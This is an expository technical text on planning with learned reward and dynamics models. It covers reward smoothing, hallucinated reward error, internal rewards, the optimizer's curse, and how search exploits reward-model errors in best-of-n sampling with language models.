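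*Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) reports this problem when designers change the reward deliberately. They often do this to make a task harder as a model-free agent improves, but an agent with a learned world model first has to unlearn the old reward. The paper splits the reward into a basic part and a part for smooth movement. The agent learns to predict both from the start, but the smoothness reward only counts once the agent is competent. This works because the designers know in advance what they will want later, but the owner of the tidying robot may not know that.

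### Why predictors ignore rare rewards

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when a block touches the bottom of a bin, and 0 at every other step. The camera doesn't show the exact moment of contact. If a reward model predicts the reward one step late, its squared error is 1 at the step when the reward arrived and 1 at the next step, where the model predicted it, for a total of 2. If it predicts 0 throughout, the total is 1. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why reward models omit sparse rewards from their predictions.

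If the contact could have happened at any of nine steps, the model's best prediction is a reward of 1/9 at each, which reduces the error only from 1 to 0.89. The planner then receives nine small rewards instead of one clear reward at the right step.

*DreamSmooth* changes the rewards the model has to predict. Before storing an episode, it spreads each reward over nearby steps:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1$$

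If the weights f spread the reward equally over nine steps, each step gets 1/9. Predicting this pattern one step late gives a total squared error of 2 × (1/9)² = 0.025, while predicting no reward gives 9 × (1/9)² = 0.11, so a slightly mistimed prediction is now better than none. The total reward is unchanged if we ignore discounting, and the method adds one line of code.

### Evidence that reward prediction limits performance

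Lee and colleagues first looked at where DreamerV3 went wrong without smoothing. In RoboDesk, a simulated arm has to complete three tasks in order and earns a bonus of 300 for each. The reward model did not reliably detect when the second task was completed, and the agent got stuck after learning the first. In a simulated earthmoving task, the model missed the rewards for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped the rocks outside it.

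Smoothing substantially improved DreamerV3 on both tasks and on a third, in which a robot hand rotates a block to a series of positions. It also helped two other agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, with the hand task. It made little difference on standard benchmarks where the reward was already easy to predict. Most comparisons used only three training runs per method, but the improvements occurred on the tasks where the reward model had been failing.

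The experiments also tested other explanations for the missed rewards. Training the reward model on more sequences with sparse rewards helped, but less than smoothing did, so a shortage of examples was only part of the problem. Enlarging the reward model from four layers to six made almost no difference. Squared error cannot be the whole explanation either, because DreamerV3 normally trains its reward model with a different loss and still missed the rewards.

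Better detection of rewards did not always produce a better agent. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, smoothing improved the prediction of 15 of 19 achievements, but agents trained with two of the three smoothing methods played worse than those trained without smoothing. Those two methods spread each reward to earlier steps as well as later ones, so the model had to predict rewards before they arrived and often predicted some that never came. Performance was best when Lee and colleagues spread rewards only to later steps, and worst when they spread them only to earlier steps. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found that smoothing helped in most environments once training had stabilised, but harmed performance in the most complex one. Performance also deteriorated markedly when smoothing began at the start of training.

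Li and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 failed on all of their 20 simulated manipulation tasks when the only reward was for finishing. Reward-model error isn't necessarily to blame, because if the goal lies beyond the planner's horizon, even a perfect reward model returns 0 for every plan. Their method, SLOPE, therefore trains the reward model to predict something more informative than the reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

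Φ is the agent's estimate of a state's value, which the method biases upwards so that rare successes count for more. If Φ rises from 3 to 6 and γ is 1, the step earns a bonus of 3, and stepping back loses it. Standing still earns no bonus, so the agent can't gain by waiting at the top of a ladder, as it can when the ladder carries a reward. As long as Φ stays fixed, the best policy for the new reward is also best for the original one.

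The table compares SLOPE and MoDem on a real robot arm. MoDem is a similar agent that predicts the sparse reward itself. The table also includes tests in which Shen and colleagues used predicted rewards to rank candidate actions from ReAct, a method that has a language model reason before each action.

| Task | Source | Success without the new reward predictions | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
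| Press a button | Li and colleagues | 65% | 100% |
| Push a cube | Li and colleagues | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a cube | Li and colleagues | 35% | 65% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | Shen and colleagues | 34% | 56% |
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | Shen and colleagues | 85% | 93% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | Shen and colleagues | 23% | 35% |

Each robot result comes from 20 trials, so the difference in grasping is 13 successes against 7. SLOPE also includes changes that speed up training, but removing them in simulation had only a small effect, whereas removing the new reward and its optimistic value estimates severely reduced performance. The results from Shen and colleagues show that ranking actions by predicted reward helps an agent that did not do so before, but not how much of the gain would disappear with a less accurate predictor.

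### The case for learning the reward

A learned reward model can make a slow evaluator usable. An owner who needs a minute per room can rate 1,000 rooms in about 17 hours. If the trained network takes a millisecond per prediction, it can then score 1,000 imagined rooms per second. The owner also doesn't have to be there when the robot decides. Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage that the user doesn't have to give feedback on every interaction, since agents can take weeks of real time to learn a single Atari game.

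Learning also works when nobody can write the evaluator as a program. Leike and colleagues argue that some of what users want may lack a simple formal definition, but that machine learning has worked for such concepts before, such as telling cats from dogs. They also assume that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, a person can train an agent to do things the person couldn't do.

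A model that generalises well can estimate rewards for actions the agent has never taken. If the robot has lost points for breaking a plate and a glass, it may predict a low reward for breaking the vase without having to try it. Leike and colleagues consider this essential in the real world, where an agent has to learn about some unsafe states without visiting them.

Shen and colleagues show that how an agent describes a state can greatly affect this kind of generalisation. Their system uses a language model to break each observation into objects and their attributes, such as a mug and its location, and predicts the reward from how closely these match the goal. Without any training on rewards, it had an average error of 0.297 across the five environments, close to the 0.282 of the model trained on all of them. It needs a goal stated in words, so it would be of little use to a robot whose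 owner can recognise a pleasant room but can't describe one in advance.

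## When the exact evaluator misleads an imperfect planner

With a perfect dynamics model, the tidying robot chose the right plan when it called the evaluator and the wrong one when it used its learned reward model. A flawed dynamics model can reverse this result. It may predict states that never occur in the world, and an evaluator that is exact for every real state can return a useless score for an impossible one.

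### Scoring a screen that cannot occur

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem in Shooter, a simple video game. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets upwards at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point. A bullseye, which is a hit in the middle of a target, earns 20 points, and any other hit earns 10. The target then explodes, and the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

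The agent's dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a patch of 7 × 5 pixels around the same position in the current screen. For some pixels of a target, this patch is too small to include the bullet underneath, so the model can't predict how they will change when the target explodes. The resulting errors produce a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

The planner should score this screen as 20, because in the real game the bullet would have hit the bullseye. But a reward function could return 20, 0 or −500 for it and still be exact for every screen that can occur. More examples of real screens wouldn't show which value is right, since none of them looks like this.

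The perfect reward function in Talvitie's experiments is probably what someone who knows the rules would write. It checks the three target positions for an explosion, returns the right number of points if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't, and subtracts 1 for a shot. Suppose a bullet would hit the bullseye three steps after the agent fires. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shot is worth −1 + 0.9³ × 20 = 13.58. But the planner imagines the garbled explosion, gets 0 for it, and scores the shot at −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent doesn't shoot.

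### Two bounds on the planner's error

Talvitie analyses a simple planner. For each available action, it simulates many rollouts that start with that action and continue with random ones, then picks the action with the highest average return. The *value error* is the average gap between the returns the model predicts for such rollouts and the returns they would earn in the world. The agent's loss compared with a better policy is at most 4/(1 − γ) times the value error, plus a term for the planner's own limitations. With γ = 0.9 that factor is 40, so in the worst case a small value error can lead to a large loss.

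The standard bound on the value error adds the reward model's error on real states to the error of the dynamics model:

$$\text{value error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(s_t,a_t)\right| + 2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here T is the length of a rollout, s is the real state, and z is the imagined state after the same actions. Rewards lie between 0 and M, and P̂ is the probability that the dynamics model gives to the correct next state. An exact reward function makes the first sum zero. The second sum counts the largest possible reward error for every wrong state, whatever score the planner gives that state.

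Talvitie's alternative compares the rewards directly. If we run the same actions in the world and in the model side by side, we can subtract the predicted reward of each imagined state from the reward of the real state at the same step:

$$\text{value error} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\right|$$

The right-hand side is the *hallucinated reward error*, so named because the model has made up the state z.

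Suppose a bullet is about to hit a bullseye in a two-step rollout, the model is certain to imagine the garbled explosion, and the reward model is exact on real screens. Ignoring the cost of shots, rewards lie between 0 and 20. The standard bound is then 2 × 20 × 0.9 = 36, however the planner scores the garbled screen. The hallucinated reward error is 0 if the planner scores that screen as 20 and 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the planner scores it as 0, which equals the true value error in both cases.

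Talvitie proves that the second bound is never larger than the first. When the imagined state is correct, both bounds include only the ordinary reward error. When it is wrong, the second includes the actual difference between the rewards, which is at most M, while the first always includes at least M.

The proof assumes that the world is deterministic and that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the current state. If they did, the agent might turn left in the world and right in the model, and the two rollouts would no longer be comparable. In a random world, even a perfect model can have hallucinated reward error. Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 10 or 0, and the model simulates its own toss. The real and imagined rewards differ by 10 half the time, so the error is 5 even though the model's expected reward is correct.

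Talvitie says these assumptions are less restrictive than they sound. Planners most commonly choose rollout actions at random, which satisfies the second assumption. A deterministic world can also be so complicated that it looks random to the agent, as Atari games often do to people.

The second bound has no separate term for dynamics error. In principle, a dynamics model could look nothing like the world and still be good for planning, as long as its states led to the right rewards. Talvitie sees this as theoretical support for the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, which train their dynamics only to improve reward prediction. But a sequence of rewards may be much harder to learn to predict than states, especially when rewards are sparse. The imagined states must also contain enough information to predict reward. For example, if a model always imagines the same screen, no reward function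 can distinguish a hit from a miss.

### Training the reward model on imagined states

The second bound suggests a way to train a reward model for a particular flawed dynamics model:

1. Start the world and the dynamics model in the same state.
2. Run the same random actions in both.
3. At each step, store the imagined state together with the reward the agent received in the world.
4. Train the reward model on these pairs.

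The garbled explosion now appears in the training data with a reward of 20, because the agent earned 20 when the real bullet hit the bullseye. Ordinary training would have stored the real screen instead. An agent that knows the reward function can still use it to supply the rewards in step 3, but it applies the function to the real state.

Talvitie compared this method with the perfect reward function and with a reward model trained on real screens. Talvitie also trained the dynamics model with two algorithms. DAgger-MC trains it on real screens, while Hallucinated DAgger-MC trains it to predict the next real screen from an imagined one, so that it learns to correct its own mistakes. The planner imagined 50 rollouts of 20 steps for each action, and every result is an average over 50 trials.

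The table gives the results with Hallucinated DAgger-MC in three versions of the game.

| What the dynamics model can't predict | Perfect reward function | Reward learned from real screens | Reward learned from imagined screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it sees 7 × 7 pixels) | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than the perfect function | About as good as DAgger-MC |
| The movement of bullseyes that slide from side to side | Much better than DAgger-MC, but worst of the three | Better | Best |
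| The shape of explosions (it sees a smaller patch) | Fails | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect model |

DAgger-MC did about as well as a planner with a perfect model in the first version and failed in the other two versions. Training the reward model on imagined screens made DAgger-MC better than random play when the bullseyes moved.

The perfect reward function did worst of the three even in the first version, where an accurate dynamics model was possible. Hallucinated DAgger-MC learns from noisier data, so its dynamics model still made small mistakes. The perfect function checked for specific arrangements of pixels, which were less likely to appear in a flawed rollout. The reward model trained on real screens generalised well to slightly wrong ones, which Talvitie calls a coincidence because it was not trained to score them.

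Shooter is a small game, and the method has to reset the world to chosen states, which may not be possible elsewhere. Talvitie generated some of those states by following the optimal policy, which an agent would not normally know. The perfect reward function failed because of how it handled impossible screens. A function that returned 20 for anything resembling a bullseye explosion would have been equally exact on real screens and might have worked much better.

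### How errors grow with the length of a rollout

Even if every imagined state gets a sensible score, small errors in the dynamics can add up over a rollout. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive how quickly this can happen. Suppose the dynamics model adds an error of at most ε_F at each step and multiplies any existing error by at most L_F. The distance e between the imagined and real states then satisfies

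$$e_{k+1} \le L_F\, e_k + \varepsilon_F$$

If L_F is 1 and the rollout starts from the correct state, the error after k steps is at most kε_F. The reward model turns each unit of distance into a reward error of at most L_R, and it adds an error of its own of at most ε_R. Over H steps, without discounting, this gives

$$\text{return error} \le L_R\,\varepsilon_F\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2} + \varepsilon_R H$$

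The dynamics model's part of the bound on return error grows with the square of the horizon, because an error in an early step affects every state after it. The reward model's part grows only linearly. If L_R is 1 and both one-step errors are 0.1, the dynamics contribute up to 4.5 to the return error over 10 steps and the reward model up to 1. Over 20 steps, they contribute up to 19 and 2. An exact evaluator removes only the reward model's part, which reduces the bound from 5.5 to 4.5 over 10 steps and from 21 to 19 over 20.

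If L_F is above 1, the bound on the state error grows geometrically. If L_F is below 1, the state error levels off and the return error grows at most linearly.

The bound is informative only if similar states have similar rewards. In Shooter, a few wrong pixels can change the score from 20 to 0, so L_R is very large and the bound is loose.

These are worst cases, and real errors may behave differently. Song and Cai tested six dynamics models on simulated networks. For five of them, the median prediction error was lower after 32 steps than after one. The plans still lost substantially more return with a 32-step horizon than with a one-step horizon. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several methods that reduce error accumulation but concludes that none eliminates it.

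### Missing rewards in imagined Atari games

An imagined rollout can look convincing and still mislead the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a model may produce a coherent future without preserving the order of the candidate actions. *Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) investigates where in a rollout this failure occurs.

For each Atari game, Liu and Tang trained a detector to read the reward from two consecutive frames. The detector had to be accurate on real frames, so it resembled an evaluator that is nearly exact on real states. They then applied it unchanged to imagined rollouts of 60 steps, replaced some of the imagined frames with real ones, and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared.

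Replacing the few frames around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70 percent of the error, compared with 17 percent for the same number of randomly chosen frames. The imagined frames at these moments looked no worse than the others, with a median pixel error 0.85 times as large. Restoring them also reduced the return lost by choosing the wrong plan out of eight, from a median of 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalised scale.

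The dynamics models often failed to draw the event that earned the reward. In the game Freeway, the detector found only 9 percent of the rewards in frames from a model that Liu and Tang trained to minimise squared pixel error. Allowing the reward to appear up to eight steps early or late raised this to only 15 percent. When they replaced the model with a diffusion network, the kind many image generators use, the detector found 94 percent of the rewards and the average return error fell from 0.60 to 0.15. This improvement came from better imagined frames and did not require a better detector.

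Imagined states can also receive too much reward. In the game Boxing, the detector assigned one model's rollouts an average return of 6.67, but the true return was 2.31. Most of that error came from frames in which the real game gave no reward.

### A different reward for a limited planner

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows that a limited planner can sometimes earn more of the true reward by maximising a different one. The paper distinguishes the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the *internal reward* that the agent uses to score its plans.

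Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, formulate the choice of an internal reward as the *optimal reward problem*. Let θ be the parameters of the internal reward. The designer looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{designer's return} \mid \text{the agent plans with } R(\cdot\,;\theta)\,\right]$$

The designer lets the agent act on each candidate reward, measures the results by the designer's own reward, and keeps the candidate that led to the best results. If the designer's reward is one of the candidates, the best choice can't do worse than using that reward directly.

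Their main example is a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. The bird gets a reward of 1 for eating the worm, and a new one then appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. It could plan arbitrarily far ahead, but its model treated what it saw at that moment as the complete state, so it couldn't keep track of which corridors it had already searched.

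Sorg and colleagues gave this bird an internal reward with two parts:

$$R_I = 0.147\cdot(\text{has just eaten}) + 0.989\cdot\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second bracket is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.9 if it was 10 steps ago. So the bird gets a bonus for doing things it hasn't done recently, which keeps it moving between corridors.

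With the designer's reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random. With the internal reward, it ate one about every 13 steps. The table shows this experiment and two others, converted to worms per 10,000 steps.

| Limitation | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Best reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird can't see distant worms | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
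| The bird can't tell two places in a dark room apart | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| The bird's model doesn't account for a fan that blows it away from the worm | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. With the internal reward, which included a penalty for actions whose results the model had predicted badly, the bird learned to take the longer way around. The same kind of penalty made it walk around the fan. A single set of rounded weights worked well in both environments.

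An internal reward can also compensate for shallow search. When the bird could see the worm but sometimes had to plan 8 steps ahead to reach it, a reward different from the designer's helped greatly at intermediate search depths, in some cases at least as much as searching two steps further. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird didn't plan and acted randomly, or at depths of 8 or more, where the bird already acted optimally on the designer's reward.

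Sorg and colleagues prove that the right internal reward can overcome any error in the dynamics model if it has a separate entry for every observation and action. Suppose an action should score 2, but the model wrongly predicts that it leads to a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the planner adds 9 for that state, so the designer can set the action's own reward to −7 to bring the total to 2.

In an experiment with a model that left out the walls between the corridors, agents that learned their internal reward in this form eventually reached the optimal return, but they took more than 10 times as long as with a correct model. The agent that ignored its model learned fastest. A learned reward can therefore compensate for a bad model, but planning with that model may be a waste of effort.

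An agent with an internal reward still needs the designer's reward to score real outcomes while the designer or the agent searches for better parameters. The internal reward may also become unsuitable if the agent improves. For the bird that couldn't see distant worms, the internal reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating. If the bird could later see every worm, the same reward might keep it exploring the corridors when it should go straight to food.

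### Calling the evaluator where the model is reliable

Calling the exact evaluator is useful to the extent that the imagined states get the details that determine the reward right. A chess program doesn't have this problem because the rules give it the exact position after every move, and neither does AlphaEvolve, because it runs the actual program it has proposed. But an agent that scores imagined video frames can lose most of the benefit if its model leaves out a few important events.

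A planner can respond by using shorter rollouts where its dynamics model is poor. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the reward function, and train a second estimator to predict how much error the dynamics model will accumulate over h steps from state s. The agent learns this estimate, Ê(s, h), in the same way as a value function, with the model's error at each step in place of the reward. It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over rollouts of different lengths, with weights

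$$\omega(h\mid s) \propto e^{-\hat E(s,h)/\tau}$$

where τ determines how sharply the weight falls as the error rises. If the predicted error is very large, nearly all the weight goes to h = 0, and the agent relies on its learned value function without imagining anything.

Xiao and colleagues tested this in a maze with four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. A method with a fixed rollout length failed to learn. The adaptive method used longer rollouts where the model was accurate and did better than both the fixed-length method and a model-free one.

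The estimator measures how far an imagined state is from the real one, whether or not the difference affects the reward. It could cut a rollout short because of an irrelevant error in the background, or let one continue when a few wrong pixels hide a bullseye. In the Atari experiments, replacing the frames with the largest squared pixel error removed only 15 percent of the return error, slightly less than replacing frames at random did.

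## How errors in the learned model change the chosen plan and the cost of search

Suppose again that the tidying robot has a perfect dynamics model, so only its learned reward model can be wrong. The reward model predicts 9 for plan A, 6 for plan B and 12 for plan C, while the evaluator would return 10, 6 and −5.

### Predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low

Suppose the robot faces the same room every day. It is *greedy*, meaning it always carries out the plan with the highest predicted reward. After each attempt, it replaces the prediction for that plan with the reward it received. On the first day it carries out C and receives −5, which is 15 less than it would have received from A. The prediction for C drops from 12 to −5, so the robot carries out A from the second day on and loses the 15 only once.

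Now suppose the model is right about B and C but predicts 4 for A instead of 10. The robot carries out B and gets the 6 it expected, so it sees no error to correct. It never tries A, so it never receives the reward that would show the prediction is wrong. It therefore gets 4 less than it could have every day, which adds up to 1,460 over a year. By the fourth day it has lost 16, more than it lost in total from overestimating C, although the prediction for A was off by only 6 and the prediction for C was off by 17.

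A designer can avoid this trap by setting the initial predictions too high, so that the robot tries every plan at least once. Discovering A this way would do little harm, but discovering C would do a lot if nobody can replace the vase. The robot could also repeat the loss from C if other plans resemble it. A robot that can imagine a thousand ways of sweeping things into cupboards could lose 15 on each of them, unless its reward model generalises from the first broken vase.

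### A bound on the lost reward

If we know how wrong the reward model can be at each step, we can limit the damage to a whole plan. Suppose its prediction is never off by more than ε for any state the robot can reach. For any plan π, the predicted return Ĝ then differs from the true return G by at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

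Let π* be the plan with the highest true return and π̂ the plan with the highest predicted return, which the robot carries out. We can split the loss into three differences:

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) = \left[G(\pi^*) - \hat G(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat G(\pi^*) - \hat G(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat G(\hat\pi) - G(\hat\pi)\right] \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest predicted return. The other two are each at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the robot loses at most 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no plan can return more than 100, so the loss can be up to a fifth of the maximum return.

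The loss can be that large. Suppose one plan earns 1 at every step and another earns 0.8, and the model predicts 0.9 for both. If the robot picks the worse plan, it loses 0.2 per step forever, a discounted total of 20. Over a horizon of 25 steps, the loss from the same error is at most 4.4.

The bound holds only if ε limits the model's error in every state the planner may imagine and the planner finds the plan with the highest prediction. Training usually minimises an average error instead. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 could mean that the model is exact in 99 states out of 100 and off by 1 in the other, and the planner may well reach that state.

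### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The highest-scoring plan's score is probably due partly to luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

Suppose three plans are all worth 0, and each prediction contains a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is as likely to be too low as too high, but the robot picks the plan with the highest prediction, and that prediction averages 0.85. The average rises to 1.54 with 10 plans, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

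Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate v̂ for i is at least as high as the one for j, and the true value v of i is at most that of j, so

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j$$

The truly best option does not depend on the estimates, so the right-hand side averages 0. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages at least 0.

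All the plans in the example are worth the same, so the robot can't choose wrongly among them. The inflated score does harm when the robot compares it with a value it knows exactly. Suppose carrying out any plan uses battery power worth 2 points. With 10 plans, the best score averages 1.54, and the robot usually stays where it is. With 1,000 plans, the best score averages 3.24, and the robot usually uses 2 points of battery power on a plan worth nothing.

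The disappointment shrinks when the plans differ more in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives an average disappointment of 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best of these options 73 percent of the time. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

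The overestimate of the chosen plan's value also shrinks when the estimates for different plans have similar errors. Suppose two plans are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75 percent of cases, so the higher estimate is 0.5 points too high on average. This average falls to 0 if both estimates always err in the same direction.

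Smith and Winkler recommend treating an estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with prior expectations. If the true values vary around 0 with variance V, and a score has an error variance of W, the corrected score is the original multiplied by V/(V + W). If V is 1, a familiar plan with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.1 gets 1.8, while an unfamiliar plan with a score of 3 and an error variance of 2 gets 1, so the robot switches to the familiar plan. If all the error variances are equal, every score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change.

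Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probability distributions. The correction can also preserve the other kind of mistake, because a greedy robot that lowers its estimates for unfamiliar plans is less likely to try them and may never learn that one of them was as good as plan A.

### How much extra search the noise requires

When plans do differ in value, noisy scores still help the robot find good ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of the true value X and independent noise Z. If both follow normal distributions with mean 0, the expected true value of a plan with score x̂ is

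$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x$$

If the true values vary as much as the errors, then on average half of a plan's score is its true value and the rest is error. The scores are spread √2 times as widely as the true values, so the highest score is on average √2 times the highest true value. The plan with that score has a true value of about half its score, and half of √2 is 0.71, so the robot gains on average 71 percent of what it would gain by calling the evaluator on the same plans.

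The robot can make up the difference by searching more, but the number of plans it must score rises steeply. The best of 10 exactly scored plans has an average value of 1.54, and the robot needs about 42 noisily scored plans to match it. To match the best of 100 exactly scored plans, it needs about 3,000, because the maximum grows so slowly with the number of plans.

Despite its errors, the learned model may be the better choice. It can score 3,000 rooms in three seconds, at a millisecond each, while the owner would need an hour and forty minutes to rate 100.

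### Search that exploits the errors

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the model scores most plans exactly, but 1 plan in 100 resembles C, with a predicted reward of 12 and a true reward of −5. The other plans have values from a standard normal distribution, so none comes close to 12. The robot therefore chooses a plan like C as soon as the search finds one. The chance of finding none among n plans is 0.99ⁿ.

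The table shows the average true value of the plan the robot chooses.

| Plans examined | Exact scores | Normal errors as large as the differences in value | Exact scores except for 1 plan in 100 like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −2.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −5.00 |

With normal errors, the robot often makes a *wrong choice*, carrying out a plan that the evaluator would have ranked below another plan the robot examined. Examining more plans still improves the result, but by less than it would with exact scores, so much of the robot's effort is *wasted search*.

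In the last column, the search *exploits* the reward model. The more plans the robot examines, the more reliably it chooses one that the model overrates. It would do best to stop after 8 plans. Picking the plan with the highest score is enough to cause this, even if the robot has no information about the flaw.

Errors like these are a crude version of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true values are not, and the two are unrelated, the plan chosen by a large search almost certainly scores highest because of an extreme error. On average, its true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. In the table, the result is worse than that because the plans with the largest errors are also harmful.

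### Measurements with language models

Researchers have measured this kind of exploitation most thoroughly with *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Like AlphaEvolve, the system needs no dynamics model.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true reward changes as n grows, but asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human evaluator. They used it to label the preferred answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They could then score any answer with both the evaluator and a model trained to imitate it.

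They measured the strength of the selection by how far it moves the distribution of answers away from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n this distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is its square root, the true reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. They found a similar rise and fall when they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead.

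Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation did less damage. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher beyond the point where length helps. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value. The experiments leave out the error that can arise when people's ratings differ from what they want.

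Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much search a given amount of training data can support. In their model the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over an unselected answer is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If K is below log(pM), the system could gain by searching more. Above log(pM), more search can't raise this limit and may exploit the reward model. Because K grows like log n, where n is the number of answers, the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

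The gain itself grows far more slowly. If every comparison is relevant, increasing their number from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter model as the evaluator and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable reward, and a curve proportional to log M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to distinguish them. The predicted curve fit better for the larger reward models.

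Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the average error that training minimises. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the language model's ordinary answers. The *coverage* C measures how rare the desired answers are among them. If there is one ideal answer and the language model gives it 1 percent of the time, C is 100. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which the loss is at least

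$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.25, so a small average error does little to protect a search for something rare.

Best-of-n can come close to the best possible result if the designer picks the right n and the language model is likely enough to produce good answers, but Huang and colleagues prove that it gets worse when n is too large. Their alternative also draws many answers, but limits how strongly the predicted reward can favour rare ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the alternative did not get worse with more answers.

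### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

A common test of a reward model is to give it one right and one wrong answer and check which gets the higher score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that performance on this test determines how the chance of choosing a right answer changes when the number of sampled answers, n, goes from 1 to 2, but not when n is large. In a large sample, the choice is between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, so the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

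Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both distributions are normal. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and eventually fails almost every time. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

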